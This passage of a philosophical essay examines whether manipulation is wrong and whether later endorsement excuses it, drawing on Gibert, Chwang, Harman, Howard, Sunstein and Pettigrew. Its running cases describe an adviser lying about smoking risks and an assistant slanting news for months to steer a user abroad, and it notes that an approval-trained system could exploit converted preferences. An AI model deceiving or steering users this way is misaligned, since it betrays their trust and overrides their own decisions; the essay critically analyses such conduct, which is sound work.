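Patricia Greenspan argues that the wrong of manipulation lies in the relationship between the two people, because manipulators set up unfair terms of social exchange. On this account, an exaggeration that a customer expects from a market trader could be a serious wrong if it came from her doctor.

### Gibert and Cohen

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation is never wrong just because it is manipulation. She thinks it is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. In her examples, someone makes another person reason worse without seeming to wrong him. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap by comparison. A basketball player taunts her opponent for playing it safe until he tries something reckless. A police negotiator plays on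 a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender, and owes him no apology.

Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that the police do not owe the hostage taker an apology for locking him up either, though locking people up is normally wrong. So the fact that they owe him no apology for manipulating him does not show that manipulation is normally innocent. Parmer adds that it is controversial whether such tactics are acceptable in business and sport, and that competitive conventions may explain why they are permissible there when they would be wrong elsewhere.

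Another case is harder for Gibert. Molly and Sue both like Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue is not interested. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc, because Gibert has no general theory of which rights against interference people have.

Gibert could say the same about Amy, whose friends misled her. But suppose they had instead made her feel unreasonably guilty about going back, without telling her anything false. To explain what was wrong with that, Gibert would have to say that people have a right against unfair guilt trips, and perhaps another against emotional blackmail. With enough such rights, her view would be hard to distinguish from the view that people have a right against manipulation.

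Shlomo Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad. He thinks it seems bad because we focus on extreme examples and overlook the everyday ones that ease social life. Part of this disagreement is about words, since Cohen counts ordinary tact as manipulation, and much manipulation in that broad sense is obviously harmless. We still need to know why the harmful or disrespectful kinds are wrong, and whether Irving's tactic is one of them.

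### Outweighing a wrong and removing it

How far a good outcome can justify Irving's manipulation depends on what kind of wrong manipulation is. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with a variant of the story in which Tonya is a captured terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is.

If manipulation is absolutely wrong, Irving should not do it, no matter how many people the bomb will kill. Few philosophers accept this view. If manipulation is pro tanto wrong, there is always a moral reason against it, but saving many lives can outweigh that reason. In that case Irving acts rightly overall, though he should use an honest method if one would work as well.

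If manipulation is only presumptively wrong, we should assume it is wrong unless something about the situation defeats that assumption. When something does, there is no wrong to outweigh, so Irving has no moral reason to prefer an honest method. In Parmer's terms, a pro tanto wrong allows for *exceptions*, which outweigh it, while a presumptive wrong also allows for *exemptions*, which undercut it.

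Marcia Baron combines the last two views. She holds that some settings, such as games and the theatre, defeat the presumption that manipulation is wrong, and that everywhere else manipulation is pro tanto wrong, though other considerations sometimes outweigh the wrong.

On this combined view, a good outcome might remove the wrong or only outweigh it. To tell which, we can ask whether it would have been better to reach the same outcome honestly. Nobody thinks that a poker player should have tried to win without bluffing, so the rules of poker remove the wrong. But most people think that Irving should have helped the first Tonya honestly if he could, so the benefit to her only outweighs the wrong.

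### What the adviser did wrong in SMOKING

SMOKING resembles the first Tonya case because the user had long wanted to stop. The adviser's false figure and omissions helped her to quit, and she is healthier as a result, so harm does not explain what he did wrong. The depth of her error probably does not explain it either, since the true risk would also have given her a good reason to quit.

The better explanations are about how he treated her. She asked him about her health and trusted his answer, and he betrayed that trust. In Renzo's terms, he got her to do what she had reason to do, but partly for a wrong reason, and he did not let her decide for herself using the true figures. Gibert can agree that he wronged her, but for a different reason, which is that he infringed her right not to be misled.

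The adviser can't say that her recovery removed the wrong, because it would have been better to get her to quit by telling her the truth. He can argue only that her recovery outweighed the wrong, which depends on what honest advice would have achieved. If the true figures and some practical help would have worked just as well, the lie gained her nothing and he has no justification. His case is much stronger if she had ignored honest advice for years and was in serious danger. Even then, she could fairly tell him that he should not have had to lie to her, unless she decides that she does not mind.

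## The case for letting later endorsement decide

The main attraction of letting later endorsement settle whether an influence was acceptable is that it lets the person who has to live with the result decide. If a smoker reads how her adviser misled her about her health and decides that she doesn't mind, it seems odd for anyone else to mind on her behalf, since any complaint is hers to make. By then she also knows how things turned out, which nobody knew when the adviser lied. The view would also explain why we accept doing some things to people without their agreement, such as making children go to school or treating an unconscious patient.

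### Gerald Dworkin's wager

In *Paternalism* (1972), Gerald Dworkin asked what entitles parents to restrict their children. He uses "paternalism" to mean, roughly, interference with someone's liberty for that person's own good. Children lack some of the abilities that rational decisions require (they find it very hard to put off a pleasure for long, for example), so parents may restrict them and sometimes have a duty to. But Dworkin thinks this power is morally limited because parents are betting that the child will one day see that the restrictions were wise. They should therefore be guided by what the child "will come to welcome". A father who keeps his daughter at home only because he likes the company has little reason to expect that she will come to see this as wise.

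Dworkin did not extend the wager to adults. Other philosophers had argued that when we interfere with an unreasonable adult, we only do what he would do if he were fully rational, so we are not really opposing his will. Dworkin thought this argument disguised what we do to people when we restrict their liberty. He asked instead what rational people would agree to. Even so, he thought an adult's later judgement can carry weight. He imagines a driver who refuses to wear a seat belt because he finds it too inconvenient. After a serious injury, Dworkin thinks, the driver would concede that fastening the belt had been only a small nuisance. Dworkin adds that we are more reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values than when it is about facts.

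The legal philosopher Douglas Husak, in *Paternalism and Consent*, argues that the wager on later endorsement does not justify even parents. Four-year-old Billy skips his vegetables and eats only ice cream, so his father withholds the ice cream until Billy eats the vegetables. The father has to decide at dinner and can't wait until Billy grows up to learn whether he acted rightly. Billy might become too stubborn to see the point, or a bus might kill him before he grows up. We would not conclude in either case that the father had done wrong.

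Husak shows that an interference can be acceptable without later endorsement, at least when it is mild and the person is a small child. But he has not yet shown that later endorsement is worth nothing when people give it.

### Carter's conditions

Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, built a theory on an idea that Dworkin had raised but not followed up. In her view, people have a right against interference but can give it up by consenting, either before or after the event. VanDeVeer (1979) quotes her conditions in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*. After an interference, it is enough that the person explicitly consents, or is disposed to consent if asked or given relevant information.

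Not all later consent counts. Carter's earlier thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), excludes consent that someone gains by "warping" a person's preferences and consent that results from missing information or a logical error. According to *Autonomy and Paternalism* (Phipps-Morgan, 2012), the 1977 theory also excludes consent that the interference itself caused, since otherwise a brainwasher could make his own conduct acceptable by causing his victim to consent to it. Carter also suggests ways for would-be interferers to judge when to expect consent, such as asking whether the act fits the person's permanent aims.

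Carter was writing about coercion, where these exclusions matter less. Someone who drags a man back from a cliff edge leaves his mind as it was, so the man can judge the rescue by the beliefs and values he already had. A manipulator influences the beliefs and desires that his target will later use to judge him. In SMOKING, the user gets her true beliefs back when she reads the record, and she wanted to stop smoking before the adviser told her anything. If she consents, her consent probably meets Carter's conditions. In MOVING, the user judges by values she acquired in the city the assistant steered her to, so her consent is doubtful at best.

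### Does a benefit need endorsement?

Another argument for taking endorsement seriously is that nothing improves a person's life unless she endorses it, as the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held. If someone forces a woman to go to concerts and she never sees any value in music, the concerts have not made her life better. On this view, steering someone towards a good life fails unless she comes to endorse it. The teacher would have done the student no good if the student had never come to value her new career.

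The philosopher T. M. Wilkinson rejects this requirement. He argues that for some important mistakes it is either implausible or too narrow to rule out as much paternalism as Ronald Dworkin wanted. If a man survives because of a treatment he refused, lives happily for decades, and insists out of obstinacy that the treatment did him no good, it is hard to believe him. Wilkinson also thinks the requirement gives no sensible answer when people change their minds about the value of their lives. A woman might be proud of her career at 40, think it a waste at 55, and be proud of it again at 70. It would be strange if the same years of work had been good for her, then worthless, then good again.

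Even if Ronald Dworkin were right that a person cannot benefit from something without endorsing it, it would not follow that her endorsement excuses whatever someone did to bring the benefit about.

### "As judged by themselves"

Thaler and Sunstein's standard for nudges relies on people's own judgements in a more modest way. In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) explains that the aim is to improve people's welfare, and that their own judgements are a good but imperfect test of whether a nudge has done so. He does not deny that nudging is paternalistic, but compares it to a GPS device, which can find a better route than the driver can but takes her where she has asked to go. The standard is meant to limit paternalists to helping people reach their own goals in the same way.

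Sunstein distinguishes three kinds of case. In the first, people have clear preferences before the nudge. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicines but sometimes forgets. His doctor texts him reminders, and he is very glad to get them. Edna, a professor, has long meant to join her university's retirement plan. When the university starts enrolling staff automatically and lets them opt out, she stays in and is pleased.

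In the second kind of case, people know they have a self-control problem. Ted wishes he had never started smoking but has been unable to quit. His government then requires cigarette packets to carry graphic pictures of people with lung cancer and other diseases. He can't bear to look at them, so he quits, and he is glad. The economist Robert Sugden doubted that people commonly admit to such problems. Sunstein asked about 200 people online, and 70 per cent agreed that they had some self-control issue. He calls this a preliminary test, and someone can admit to a weakness without wanting the government's help. But the result suggests that many people are in something like Ted's position.

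In the third kind, the nudge creates the preference. Mary is enrolled by default in a cheap health plan with limited cover. She likes it and has no interest in switching, but she would have felt the same about an expensive plan with better cover if that had been the default. Thomas is unsure whether to have an operation. His doctor recommends it, stressing how much he could lose by refusing, and he agrees. If the doctor had advised against it with the same emphasis, he would have followed that advice too.

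The test works best in the first two kinds of case because the person had a standard before anyone nudged her. Luke already wanted to take his medicines and Ted already wanted to quit, so they judge the results by aims the nudges did not produce. Mary had no view beforehand and would have approved of either plan afterwards, so we can't use her approval to determine which plan was better for her.

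Sunstein accepts that the test does not give a single answer in such cases, but he notes that it still excludes any option Mary would dislike. To choose among the others, he suggests studying people's welfare directly or finding out what informed people actively choose. He also recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has come to love Big Brother, and admits that it may not be entirely comforting if a nudge passes the test by changing people's preferences.

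SMOKING resembles Ted's case, and MOVING resembles Mary's. The user in SMOKING is better off by both her earlier standard and her current one, so the adviser easily passes the test even though he lied. But the test measures only her welfare, not whether he was entitled to lie to her.

### Chwang's defence of subsequent consent

Chwang took up this question of entitlement in 2009, when most philosophers thought that Carter's critics had refuted her. At every step, he compared later consent with earlier consent, which everyone agrees can make an act permissible. If an objection to later consent applies just as well to earlier consent, it can't be a reason to reject only the later kind. One critic, for instance, complained that people see their past as better than it was. Chwang replied that people can see the future too favorably as well, and we don't conclude that agreeing to something in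 advance never counts.

Much of Chwang's case depends on the claim that consenting to something is just not minding it. A graduate student once cited a draft of his paper in a dissertation and then asked for permission. Chwang had no desire for the student to cite it, but he didn't mind and said so. Husak describes a man whose wife leaves him and who later marries someone he loves even more. The man thinks his first wife did him a favour, but she could not claim, when they divide their property, that he had consented to the separation. Chwang's account lets him agree, since the man may be glad she left without having given up any claim.

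VanDeVeer found it "surpassingly mysterious" how consent today could give away a right that a person still had yesterday, since this seemed to require a cause to work backwards in time. Chwang replies that there is nothing mysterious about deciding after an event not to press charges. He adds that the future often bears on what people may do now, as when a bank lends someone money because she will pay it back. But the loan is a weak comparison, because the bank is entitled to lend if it reasonably expects repayment, and the loan officer may have done nothing wrong even if the borrower defaults. Chwang notes this possibility himself, and it matters in his next reply.

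VanDeVeer's other worry was that the person might die before she could consent. If lightning strikes her first, an interference that would have been permissible turns out to be wrong, so its morality depends on chance. Chwang says that we can judge acts either by the actual facts or by what the agent could reasonably expect. If we go by the facts, the morality of acting on prior consent can also depend on chance, since someone might trick a surgeon into believing that a patient agreed when she had refused. If we go by reasonable expectations, the surgeon did nothing wrong, but neither did someone who had good reason to expect later consent from a person who died before giving it. VanDeVeer's objection works only if we judge later consent by the facts and prior consent by reasonable expectations.

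This answers the lightning objection well, but if reasonable expectations are what count, the person's actual verdict no longer decides anything. Chwang acknowledges this, writing that on this approach the moral authority comes from "the justified expectation of consent". The last word therefore passes from the person affected to whoever can predict her well. Relying on later consent also means that a doctor has to guess, whereas he can usually ask for prior consent and wait for the answer. If he could have asked but chose to guess, he gambled with his patient's rights even if he guessed correctly.

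Chwang's best example comes from John Stuart Mill, who thought that an officer could seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge and turn him back if there was no time to warn him. Chwang's explanation is that the officer can expect the man's consent. But *The Victorian Web*'s "Weak Paternalism" denies that the interference would be wrong if the man condemned it afterwards. If so, the officer was entitled to act because the man was probably unaware of the danger and could not be warned in time, whatever he thought later.

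Tziporah Kasachkoff raised the problem of people who keep changing their minds. Someone might resent an interference, become grateful for it and later regret it. Chwang points out that people also waver before an act, and that we cannot always go by their latest opinion, because a patient might refuse while sober and agree while drunk. He considers Joel Feinberg's proposal that the most voluntary decision should count, but doubts that it works in every case. He imagines a creature that has always loved its red hat. In the only five lucid minutes of its life, it decides that the hat is demeaning and tells others never to let it wear the hat again. Chwang isn't sure whether they should let it wear the hat after that.

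He is right that both kinds of consent face this puzzle, but it is worse for later consent. A person can keep wavering for the rest of their life after the act, whereas wavering beforehand ends when the act takes place. The teacher might learn at the student's graduation that she had acted acceptably, then learn that she hadn't when the student was first made redundant, and the answer could keep changing after that.

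### Brainwashing and legitimate causes

Suppose a mad scientist brainwashes people so that they will consent to whatever he has done to them. Their consent is obviously worthless, and Chwang has to explain why. He first treats brainwashing as a change of mind in which the earlier opinion counts for more. This explanation does not work for children. A child whose parents indoctrinated her in a cult had no earlier opinion, and neither did a child whose parents raised her well. Both may later approve of their upbringing because of values their parents gave them.

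Chwang therefore looks at how the consent came about. Brainwashing produces consent by bypassing a person's rational processes, while the man on the bridge can still use his own mind to decide whether he objects. Chwang leaves the difference between legitimate and illegitimate causes of consent "nebulous" and says a consent theorist must eventually work it out.

He concedes a great deal here, because if consent counts only when it has a legitimate cause, later endorsement cannot decide the matter until we have looked into where it came from. His one clue, about skipping rational processes, is close to the strict version of the idea that manipulation bypasses reason, and it has the same weakness. The user in MOVING skipped no rational process, since she thought about the facts the assistant showed her and has thought about her new life since. A defender could add that slanted information also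 spoils consent, but he would then be judging which ways of influencing a mind are legitimate, which is the question we had hoped later endorsement would settle.

*Consent and the Formation of Preferences*, a 2026 essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, illustrates how hard it is to fill in the missing account. In one of its examples, a society keeps someone so poorly informed that she comes to believe an unproductive life has no value and forms her preferences accordingly. Consent based on such a preference seems less than fully effective. Yet the essay maintains that some preferences formed under unjust social pressure can support effective consent, so we can't discard every preference with an unjust history.

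Chwang would reply that prior consent needs a legitimate cause too, since nobody respects a "yes" that a brainwasher has produced. That is true, but we can usually judge how a surgeon obtained consent without first deciding whether the operation is acceptable. When a manipulated person later approves, the manipulation that her approval is supposed to excuse may have caused that approval.

### When the person has refused

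The last objection Chwang considers is about sex. Don Juan ignores women's refusals because he has good reason to think they will change their attitude afterwards. Critics say this is rape, whatever the women later think. Chwang first suggests that we may be misled by imagining a woman who comes to welcome the encounter. If she neither welcomes nor minds it, he says, Don Juan was arguably permitted to proceed. Few people will accept that, and he does not rely on it. His second reply is that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal at the time outweighs consent at other times. If a woman agrees one day and refuses the next, a man who goes ahead anyway rapes her, but nobody infers from this that advance consent never counts.

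The second reply is much better, but it is hard to see why only sex should have such a rule. Sun (2025), in *Can Consent Be Irrevocable?*, defends a similar rule for any serious interference with a person's body. One of her cases comes from a viral 2013 video. A woman named Jessica stood on a cliff, attached to a rope that would swing her into a canyon, and begged her boyfriend, Clayton, not to push her. He pushed her and laughed. Jessica later said in an interview that she had told him earlier that day to push her if she couldn't jump, and that afterwards she was glad he had. Sun still thinks Clayton wronged her, because she had withdrawn her consent by the time he pushed her.

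Some people will side with Clayton, since Jessica had asked for exactly what he did. Another of Sun's cases avoids that complication. A man breaks his nose and agrees to surgery that will restore its function. The surgeon also offers cosmetic work, which he clearly refuses. She is very good at predicting whether people will like their results, so she does it anyway. He wakes up, loves his new nose, and says he would have consented if he had known how it would look. Sun still thinks the surgeon has seriously wronged him. Drawing on work by Elizabeth Harman, she warns that we can easily go wrong when we reason from what someone will be glad of.

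Chwang could answer that this patient is merely grateful, and that gratitude is irrelevant. Sun therefore changes the story so that the patient wakes up upset, though not enough to press charges. Over several years his anger fades, until he no longer minds what the surgeon did. Chwang's view then implies that the surgeon did not act wrongly, which Sun finds implausible.

Chwang's other defence is that having no attitude is different from not minding, which involves considering what happened and deciding to give up any claim. Perhaps the patient's anger has just worn off. But suppose the patient thinks it over carefully and generously writes to the surgeon that he doesn't mind and will never ask for anything. If she showed the letter to her hospital as proof that she had been entitled to ignore his refusal, the hospital would still be right to discipline her.

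### Does not minding remove the wrong?

Kasachkoff compared later approval to a bicycle owner's approval of a theft. If someone steals a bicycle and the owner later approves, the approval doesn't turn the theft into a loan. Gunderson (2008) reports this example in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* and adds a reason why consent has to come first. A right to refuse treatment protects a patient by barring doctors from treating her unless she agrees beforehand. It would protect her very little if they could treat her and then wait to see whether she approved. Gunderson concludes that what people call subsequent consent is more like forgiveness or approval.

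Chwang wonders whether "forgiveness" might be the right word, though he isn't attached to it. It would be awkward for him, because we forgive people only for what we think they did wrong. His account in terms of compensation has a similar difficulty. If the owner lends the bicycle, she never has a claim against the borrower for taking it. If someone takes it without asking and she later lets the matter go, she gives up a claim she had because he wronged her. Her decision cancels what he owes her, whereas not minding in advance would have prevented the wrong.

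The graduate student who cited the draft probably had good reason to think that he could, since academics often let their students use unpublished work. His case is therefore not a counterexample, even though it is hard to believe that he wronged anyone. Friends borrow each other's umbrellas and mention it later because they usually have an understanding beforehand, which "I don't mind" confirms. If a stranger took the umbrella, an owner who said the same thing would be forgiving him. And if the professor had told the student not to cite the draft, the student would have had something to apologise for, even if the professor later shrugged it off.

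Being glad about the result therefore matters less than Carter hoped and Chwang's critics sometimes feared. It may soften a complaint, because people are seldom angry for long about something that turned out well, but a considered decision not to mind waives the complaint. The person influenced can then no longer fairly demand an apology or compensation, and other people have no business demanding them for her. Neither attitude means that the influencer was entitled to act as he did.

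Later endorsement can still be important evidence. If the user in SMOKING reads the whole record and says that she had wanted someone to frighten her into quitting, the adviser may have understood her better than we thought. If she is furious, he can hardly keep claiming that he acted for her sake and that she would eventually agree. But when he sent the false figure, he did not know how she would respond, and he had not asked her whether she would accept being misled.

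If she tells him to forget about it, he owes her nothing more. She might also tell him to exaggerate again if she ever goes back to smoking. That would be consent in advance, so a second lie might not wrong her, but the first lie still wronged her.

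## When the influence produces the endorsement

A person's later endorsement is good evidence for an influence only if she would not have endorsed a bad one. But some influences change the values she later uses to judge them, so she may approve whether or not they were good for her. Chwang considers an extreme case, in which a scientist brainwashes people into consenting. Ordinary cases are harder because the people in them think clearly and have good reasons to be glad of the influence.

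### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often decide what to do by imagining how they will feel about it later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she could either work on a paper or go to a movie. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day that she had. Someone who uses the retrospective-endorsement test to decide how to treat another person reasons in much the same way, concluding that an act is permissible because the other person will later be glad of it.

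People can go badly wrong when they choose something because they expect to be glad they did. Harman imagines a fourteen-year-old girl who is thinking of having a baby. The girl knows that a baby would make it much harder to get a good education, but also that she would love the child and be glad she hadn't waited. Even so, her future gladness is a poor reason to have the baby.

In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2023) adapts another of Harman's examples. Deborah wants a baby and can try now or in three months. She has a virus, and a child she conceives now will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits, the virus will be gone and she will have a different child, who won't face this risk. She should wait, even though if she conceives now, she will come to love this child so much that she would not exchange him for any other, and she will be glad she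 didn't wait.

Deborah's later gladness will be reasonable, because she will know all the facts and a mother can reasonably be glad that her child exists. Harman's explanation is that what it is reasonable to prefer changes over time. If I know that I will later have good grounds for believing something, arguably I should believe it already, since the truth won't have changed. Preferences are different because they depend partly on whom we love. Deborah will have a reason to prefer this child once she loves him, but she doesn't love him yet.

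Harman thinks future gladness is usually a sign that a choice is right, but isn't what makes it right. Working on her paper really was the better choice, which explains both why she should do it and why she would be glad she did. Gladness is an unreliable sign if it would be unreasonable or rest on misleading evidence. The same is true if it would come from love for a particular person, or from an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

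That inability is the problem in MOVING. The user now cares about independence and novelty, and she can no longer relate to her earlier self, who would have stayed for her family and old friends. The user in SMOKING, by contrast, remembers well what it was like to smoke and want to stop.

Harman also rejects the idea that we could rescue the test by asking how glad someone would be. She imagines a mother of four who is only just coping and knows that a fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. If the mother has the child, she will find the thought of his not existing unbearable, and if she doesn't, she will be mildly glad to have been sensible. She should not have the child, even though having him would leave her far more glad of her choice.

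### The clown's broken legs

Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, discusses choices that people make on behalf of others, especially parents for their children. One of her examples is a story told by the writer A. J. Liebling. An old clown from the Fratellini family explained on television in Paris why there were so few good young clowns. He said that when he was a child his father, "bless him", had broken his legs so that he would walk comically, but that some people would now take a poor view of that.

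The father could have correctly predicted his son's gratitude, perhaps from his own experience, but he was obviously not justified in breaking a child's legs. The clown knows exactly what his father did and approves of it. He gives process endorsement as well as outcome endorsement, and this still doesn't justify what his father did.

One explanation comes from John Rawls, who imagined a psychiatrist using shock therapy to replace a patient's philosophical belief with another. Rawls thought it irrelevant that she might later endorse the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist justifies the treatment by saying that she will be glad of it, but he can explain why she will be glad only by pointing to the treatment.

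Howard thinks Rawls moves too quickly, because all our values have causes outside us. A child may come to love music only because her parents made her take piano lessons, but she can still give good reasons for loving it. We can't discard every approval that an influence helped to produce. Sunstein gives an example that supports Howard. Jonathan enjoys talking on his phone while driving until he sees vivid warnings, and afterwards he can't imagine why anyone would do it. The warnings produced his approval, but phoning while driving was already dangerous, and he can check that for himself.

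A more specific reason to doubt the clown's approval is that his father, by breaking his legs, closed off most of the other lives he might have had. People who lose options often come to prefer what they have left without noticing it, which philosophers call adaptive preference. The clown may truly value clowning, or he may have come to prefer it because he had few other options, and his father could not have known in advance which it would be.

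Howard's remedy is to compare the person's attitudes across all the relevant futures. Someone's future attitudes support an act if he would reasonably be glad it happened *and* would reasonably regret it not happening. She doesn't compare how glad he would be in each future. Had his legs not been broken, the Fratellini boy would very likely have been glad, and a lack of options could not have explained his gladness. His future attitudes therefore favoured leaving him alone.

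Often the comparison doesn't settle which choice is better. Howard and Harman both discuss hearing parents who must decide whether a deaf baby should have cochlear implants, which give many deaf people some access to sound. Harman thinks it is worse to be deaf, and Howard doesn't accept this. But they agree that the child could grow up to be glad of either decision, and that this gladness would be reasonable. That doesn't make the two decisions equally good, and Howard concludes that the parents have to decide on other grounds.

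The user in SMOKING would be glad to have stopped and would regret having carried on, so her attitudes support stopping. The user in MOVING would be glad either way, so her attitudes support neither choice. But this second result depends on which futures we compare. The assistant spent months showing her bad news about her own city. If she had stayed after that, she might well have regretted it, and moving would then seem to pass Howard's test. The fair comparison is with a future in which the assistant never slanted the facts. Otherwise, an influencer could pass the test just by making people discontented with the alternative.

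Howard's remedy also leaves open who may decide. She focuses on parents partly to set this question aside, since parents usually have the authority to choose for a small child. An adviser has no such authority over an adult, even if he predicts the adult's attitudes perfectly.

### Glad whichever way they go

In the talk *The Transformative Experience*, L. A. Paul (2014) asks the audience to imagine having a single chance to become a modern vampire, one that drinks only the blood of humanely farmed animals. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell you it's amazing. Their enthusiasm is sincere, but they all now have a vampire's tastes, so none of them can tell you what someone with your tastes would think.

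Pettigrew reads Paul and Sunstein (2019) as raising this worry about the "as judged by themselves" test. In *Agentic preferences*, Fabian and Dold (2022) read the same paper as a defence of nudges that people assent to afterwards. They object that this would permit "manipulatively altering an actor's behaviour" on the grounds that it will be good for the person.

Fabian and Dold discuss researchers who recommended smaller plates in cafeterias to correct a visual illusion that leads people to take too much food. The researchers argued that customers were just as satisfied. But people may also judge from the size of a plate how much it is normal to eat. If so, the smaller plates may have introduced a new bias instead of removing an old one, and we can't tell which from the customers' satisfaction. Fabian and Dold would rather rely on preferences that people have built up by trying things and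 noticing how those things suit them. The user in MOVING might acquire such a preference for life abroad after some years there, but she didn't have one when the assistant began to steer her.

In a later article, *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) describe the test as indeterminate for transformative choices, since people might be happy either way. They suggest that direct measures of welfare may settle some of these cases, despite serious doubts about whether we can compare such different lives. This seems right, but it changes what the test is for, because we would then be choosing between two lives by measuring welfare rather than by relying on the person's own judgement.

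### Sugden's objection

Sunstein assumes that Thomas, the patient who follows his doctor's advice whether it is for or against an operation, will be content either way. In his reply to Sunstein, Sugden doubts this. He argues that Thomas's preference depends on how he is looking at the options, and that the doctor has only changed this for the moment, rather than replacing one preference with another. If Thomas agrees to the operation and then, shortly beforehand, reads a medical website that stresses the risks, he may wish he had refused.

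If Sugden is right, Thomas may have several later judgements, and the test has to specify which one counts. Thaler and Sunstein could say it is the one he would make if well informed and free of bias. Sugden replies that psychology gives us no reason to believe that people have a stable set of preferences beneath their mistakes. Sunstein's own example of Gretchen illustrates Sugden's point. She happily eats high-calorie lunches, knowing what is in them, until her employer moves the salads to the front of the cafeteria, and then she happily eats salad. She wasn't making a mistake before, so we can't find out which lunch she really prefers by correcting one.

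Sugden also criticises Sunstein's survey about self-control because its question began by telling people that many others believe they have a self-control problem, which is itself a nudge. He would prefer to count how many people choose to restrain themselves. For example, one British betting firm with 2.7 million online users offered a button that let gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts, and they locked about 3,000 accounts a week.

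Harman's worry is that a person's new values may be a poor guide to whether someone should have steered her, even if they are stable, as Deborah's love for her child would be. Sugden adds that a person's approval may not be stable. The user in MOVING might approve of the assistant's record after a good week in her new city and condemn it after a holiday there alone.

### Asking both before and after

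Pettigrew gives the example of a man who has no children and prefers it that way, because he values his friendships, volunteering and spare money. If he adopted a child, he would come to love the child and would strongly prefer being a parent. The government nudges him to adopt. He does, and is glad afterwards, so the nudge passes the original test. But it seems wrong to push someone towards a life he doesn't want on the basis of values he will acquire only by living it.

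An obvious repair is to require that he endorse the nudge both before and after he adopts. Since actually asking him would spoil many nudges, the nudger considers what he *would* say if he had all the relevant evidence and could think it through without bias. Before adopting, he would say no, so the nudge fails the test.

Pettigrew finds this inadequate because of a second case. Suppose the man rates life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If he adopts, his ratings will fall to 12 and 8. He prefers being a parent both before and after adopting, so the nudge passes the repaired test. But he would trade a life he values at 120 for one he will value at 12. It would be better to stay childless and feel a slight regret.

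The repaired test fails here because it depends only on which life he prefers, not on how much he values each. Pettigrew's replacement treats a person as a group of selves at different times. The self who chooses now is choosing for all of them, rather as a government chooses for citizens who disagree. A possible life's score is a weighted average of the ratings that the selves *in that life* would give it. Pettigrew still applies the test at both times, so a nudge is legitimate only if these scores favour it both before and after.

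If the man gives his present self three quarters of the weight, becoming a parent scores ¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99. Staying childless scores 120, because he would still rate it at 120 later, so the nudge fails, as it should.

The first man's result is more surprising. Pettigrew supposes that he now rates parenthood at 8 and childlessness at 12, and that as a parent he would rate parenthood at 128. With the same weights, parenthood scores ¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38, and childlessness scores 12. Pettigrew accepts that the government may then nudge him to adopt, although he began by saying that such a nudge seems illegitimate. With these numbers, childlessness scores higher only if the man gives his present self more than about 97 per cent of the weight. Anyone who still thinks the nudge is wrong must reject either the numbers or the method.

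### MOVING in numbers

The options in MOVING are more evenly matched. Pettigrew cites evidence that emigrants' values tend to shift towards those of their new country, so the change in the user's values is realistic. Suppose she now rates staying at 8 and moving at 5. If she moved, she would then rate moving at 9. If she stayed, her ties to family and friends would deepen but her life would become a little dull, and she would rate staying at 6. She would still be glad she stayed as long as she then rated moving below 6.

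Let *w* be the weight she gives her present self, so that her later self gets 1 − *w*. The scores are:

- moving: 5*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 4*w*
- staying: 8*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 + 2*w*

Moving wins if 9 − 4*w* is greater than 6 + 2*w*, which is true only when *w* is below 0.5.

| Weight on her present self | Moving | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 8 | 6.5 |

We also have to ask her after the move, when her present self is the one who lives abroad. If she gives that self a weight of *v*, moving scores 5 + 4*v* and staying scores 8 − 2*v*, so moving scores higher only if *v* is above 0.5. The move therefore passes Pettigrew's test only if she gives her later self more than half the weight both before and after the move.

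Many people won't do this. Pettigrew expects that people will often give most weight to their present selves. Suppose she gives her present self three quarters of the weight both before and after the move. Beforehand, staying scores 7.5 and moving scores 6. Afterwards, moving scores 8 and staying scores 6.5. Her later approval is then real, but the move fails the test because she would have refused it beforehand.

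### Who sets the weights?

The arithmetic does not determine what *w* should be. Pettigrew thinks she should give at least some weight to every self whose values she doesn't find morally abhorrent, because she is choosing for the whole person. She may also owe extra weight to a past self who made sacrifices for her, or to future selves who will bear most of the consequences. Within these limits, she may favour the selves in whom she recognises herself or treat them all as equally as she can.

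Treating her present and future selves equally still requires a choice about how to count them. If we count two selves, one before the move and one after, equal weights produce a tie. If she counts every year of her adult life equally, the answer depends on her age. With ten adult years behind her and forty ahead, her present values get a fifth of the weight, and moving wins by 8.2 to 6.4. With thirty behind her and ten ahead, they get three quarters, and staying wins. Both ways of counting are reasonable, as is favouring her present self because the future one seems alien to her, and only the user is entitled to choose among these options.

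But she may never have thought about how to set the weights. Pettigrew says that a nudger then needs strong evidence that she would set them in favour of the nudge if she considered the matter. Where there is no fact about how she would set them, he thinks a government should not nudge her, because governments should not shape their citizens' aims, just as they should not put party propaganda into schools. He doesn't think such a nudge would violate her autonomy, since she may endorse her new aims on reflection. He suggests that his objection to governments shaping people's aims may apply to anyone with very great power over a person's life.

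His demand for evidence is a safeguard, but an influencer can tamper with the evidence. Suppose the assistant shows the user many happy emigrants just like her. Her future self begins to feel familiar, so she gives it more weight and would now say yes even before the move. Asking her beforehand protects her only if we ask how much weight she would have given her future self without the slanted material.

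An influencer could also leave the weights alone and make the user more enthusiastic. If she came to love life abroad so much that she rated it at 20, moving would score 8.75 and staying 7.5, even with three quarters of the weight on her present self. The more completely an influence converts people, the better it does on the test, and a system that learns from people's approval could learn to exploit this. Harman's example of the mother of four shows why it is a mistake to reward strong feelings. Pettigrew could reply that his numbers measure how much someone values a life, not how excited she is about it. He would then have to explain how to tell whether a 9 from one self means the same as a 9 from another with very different values.

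### What a favourable sum would justify

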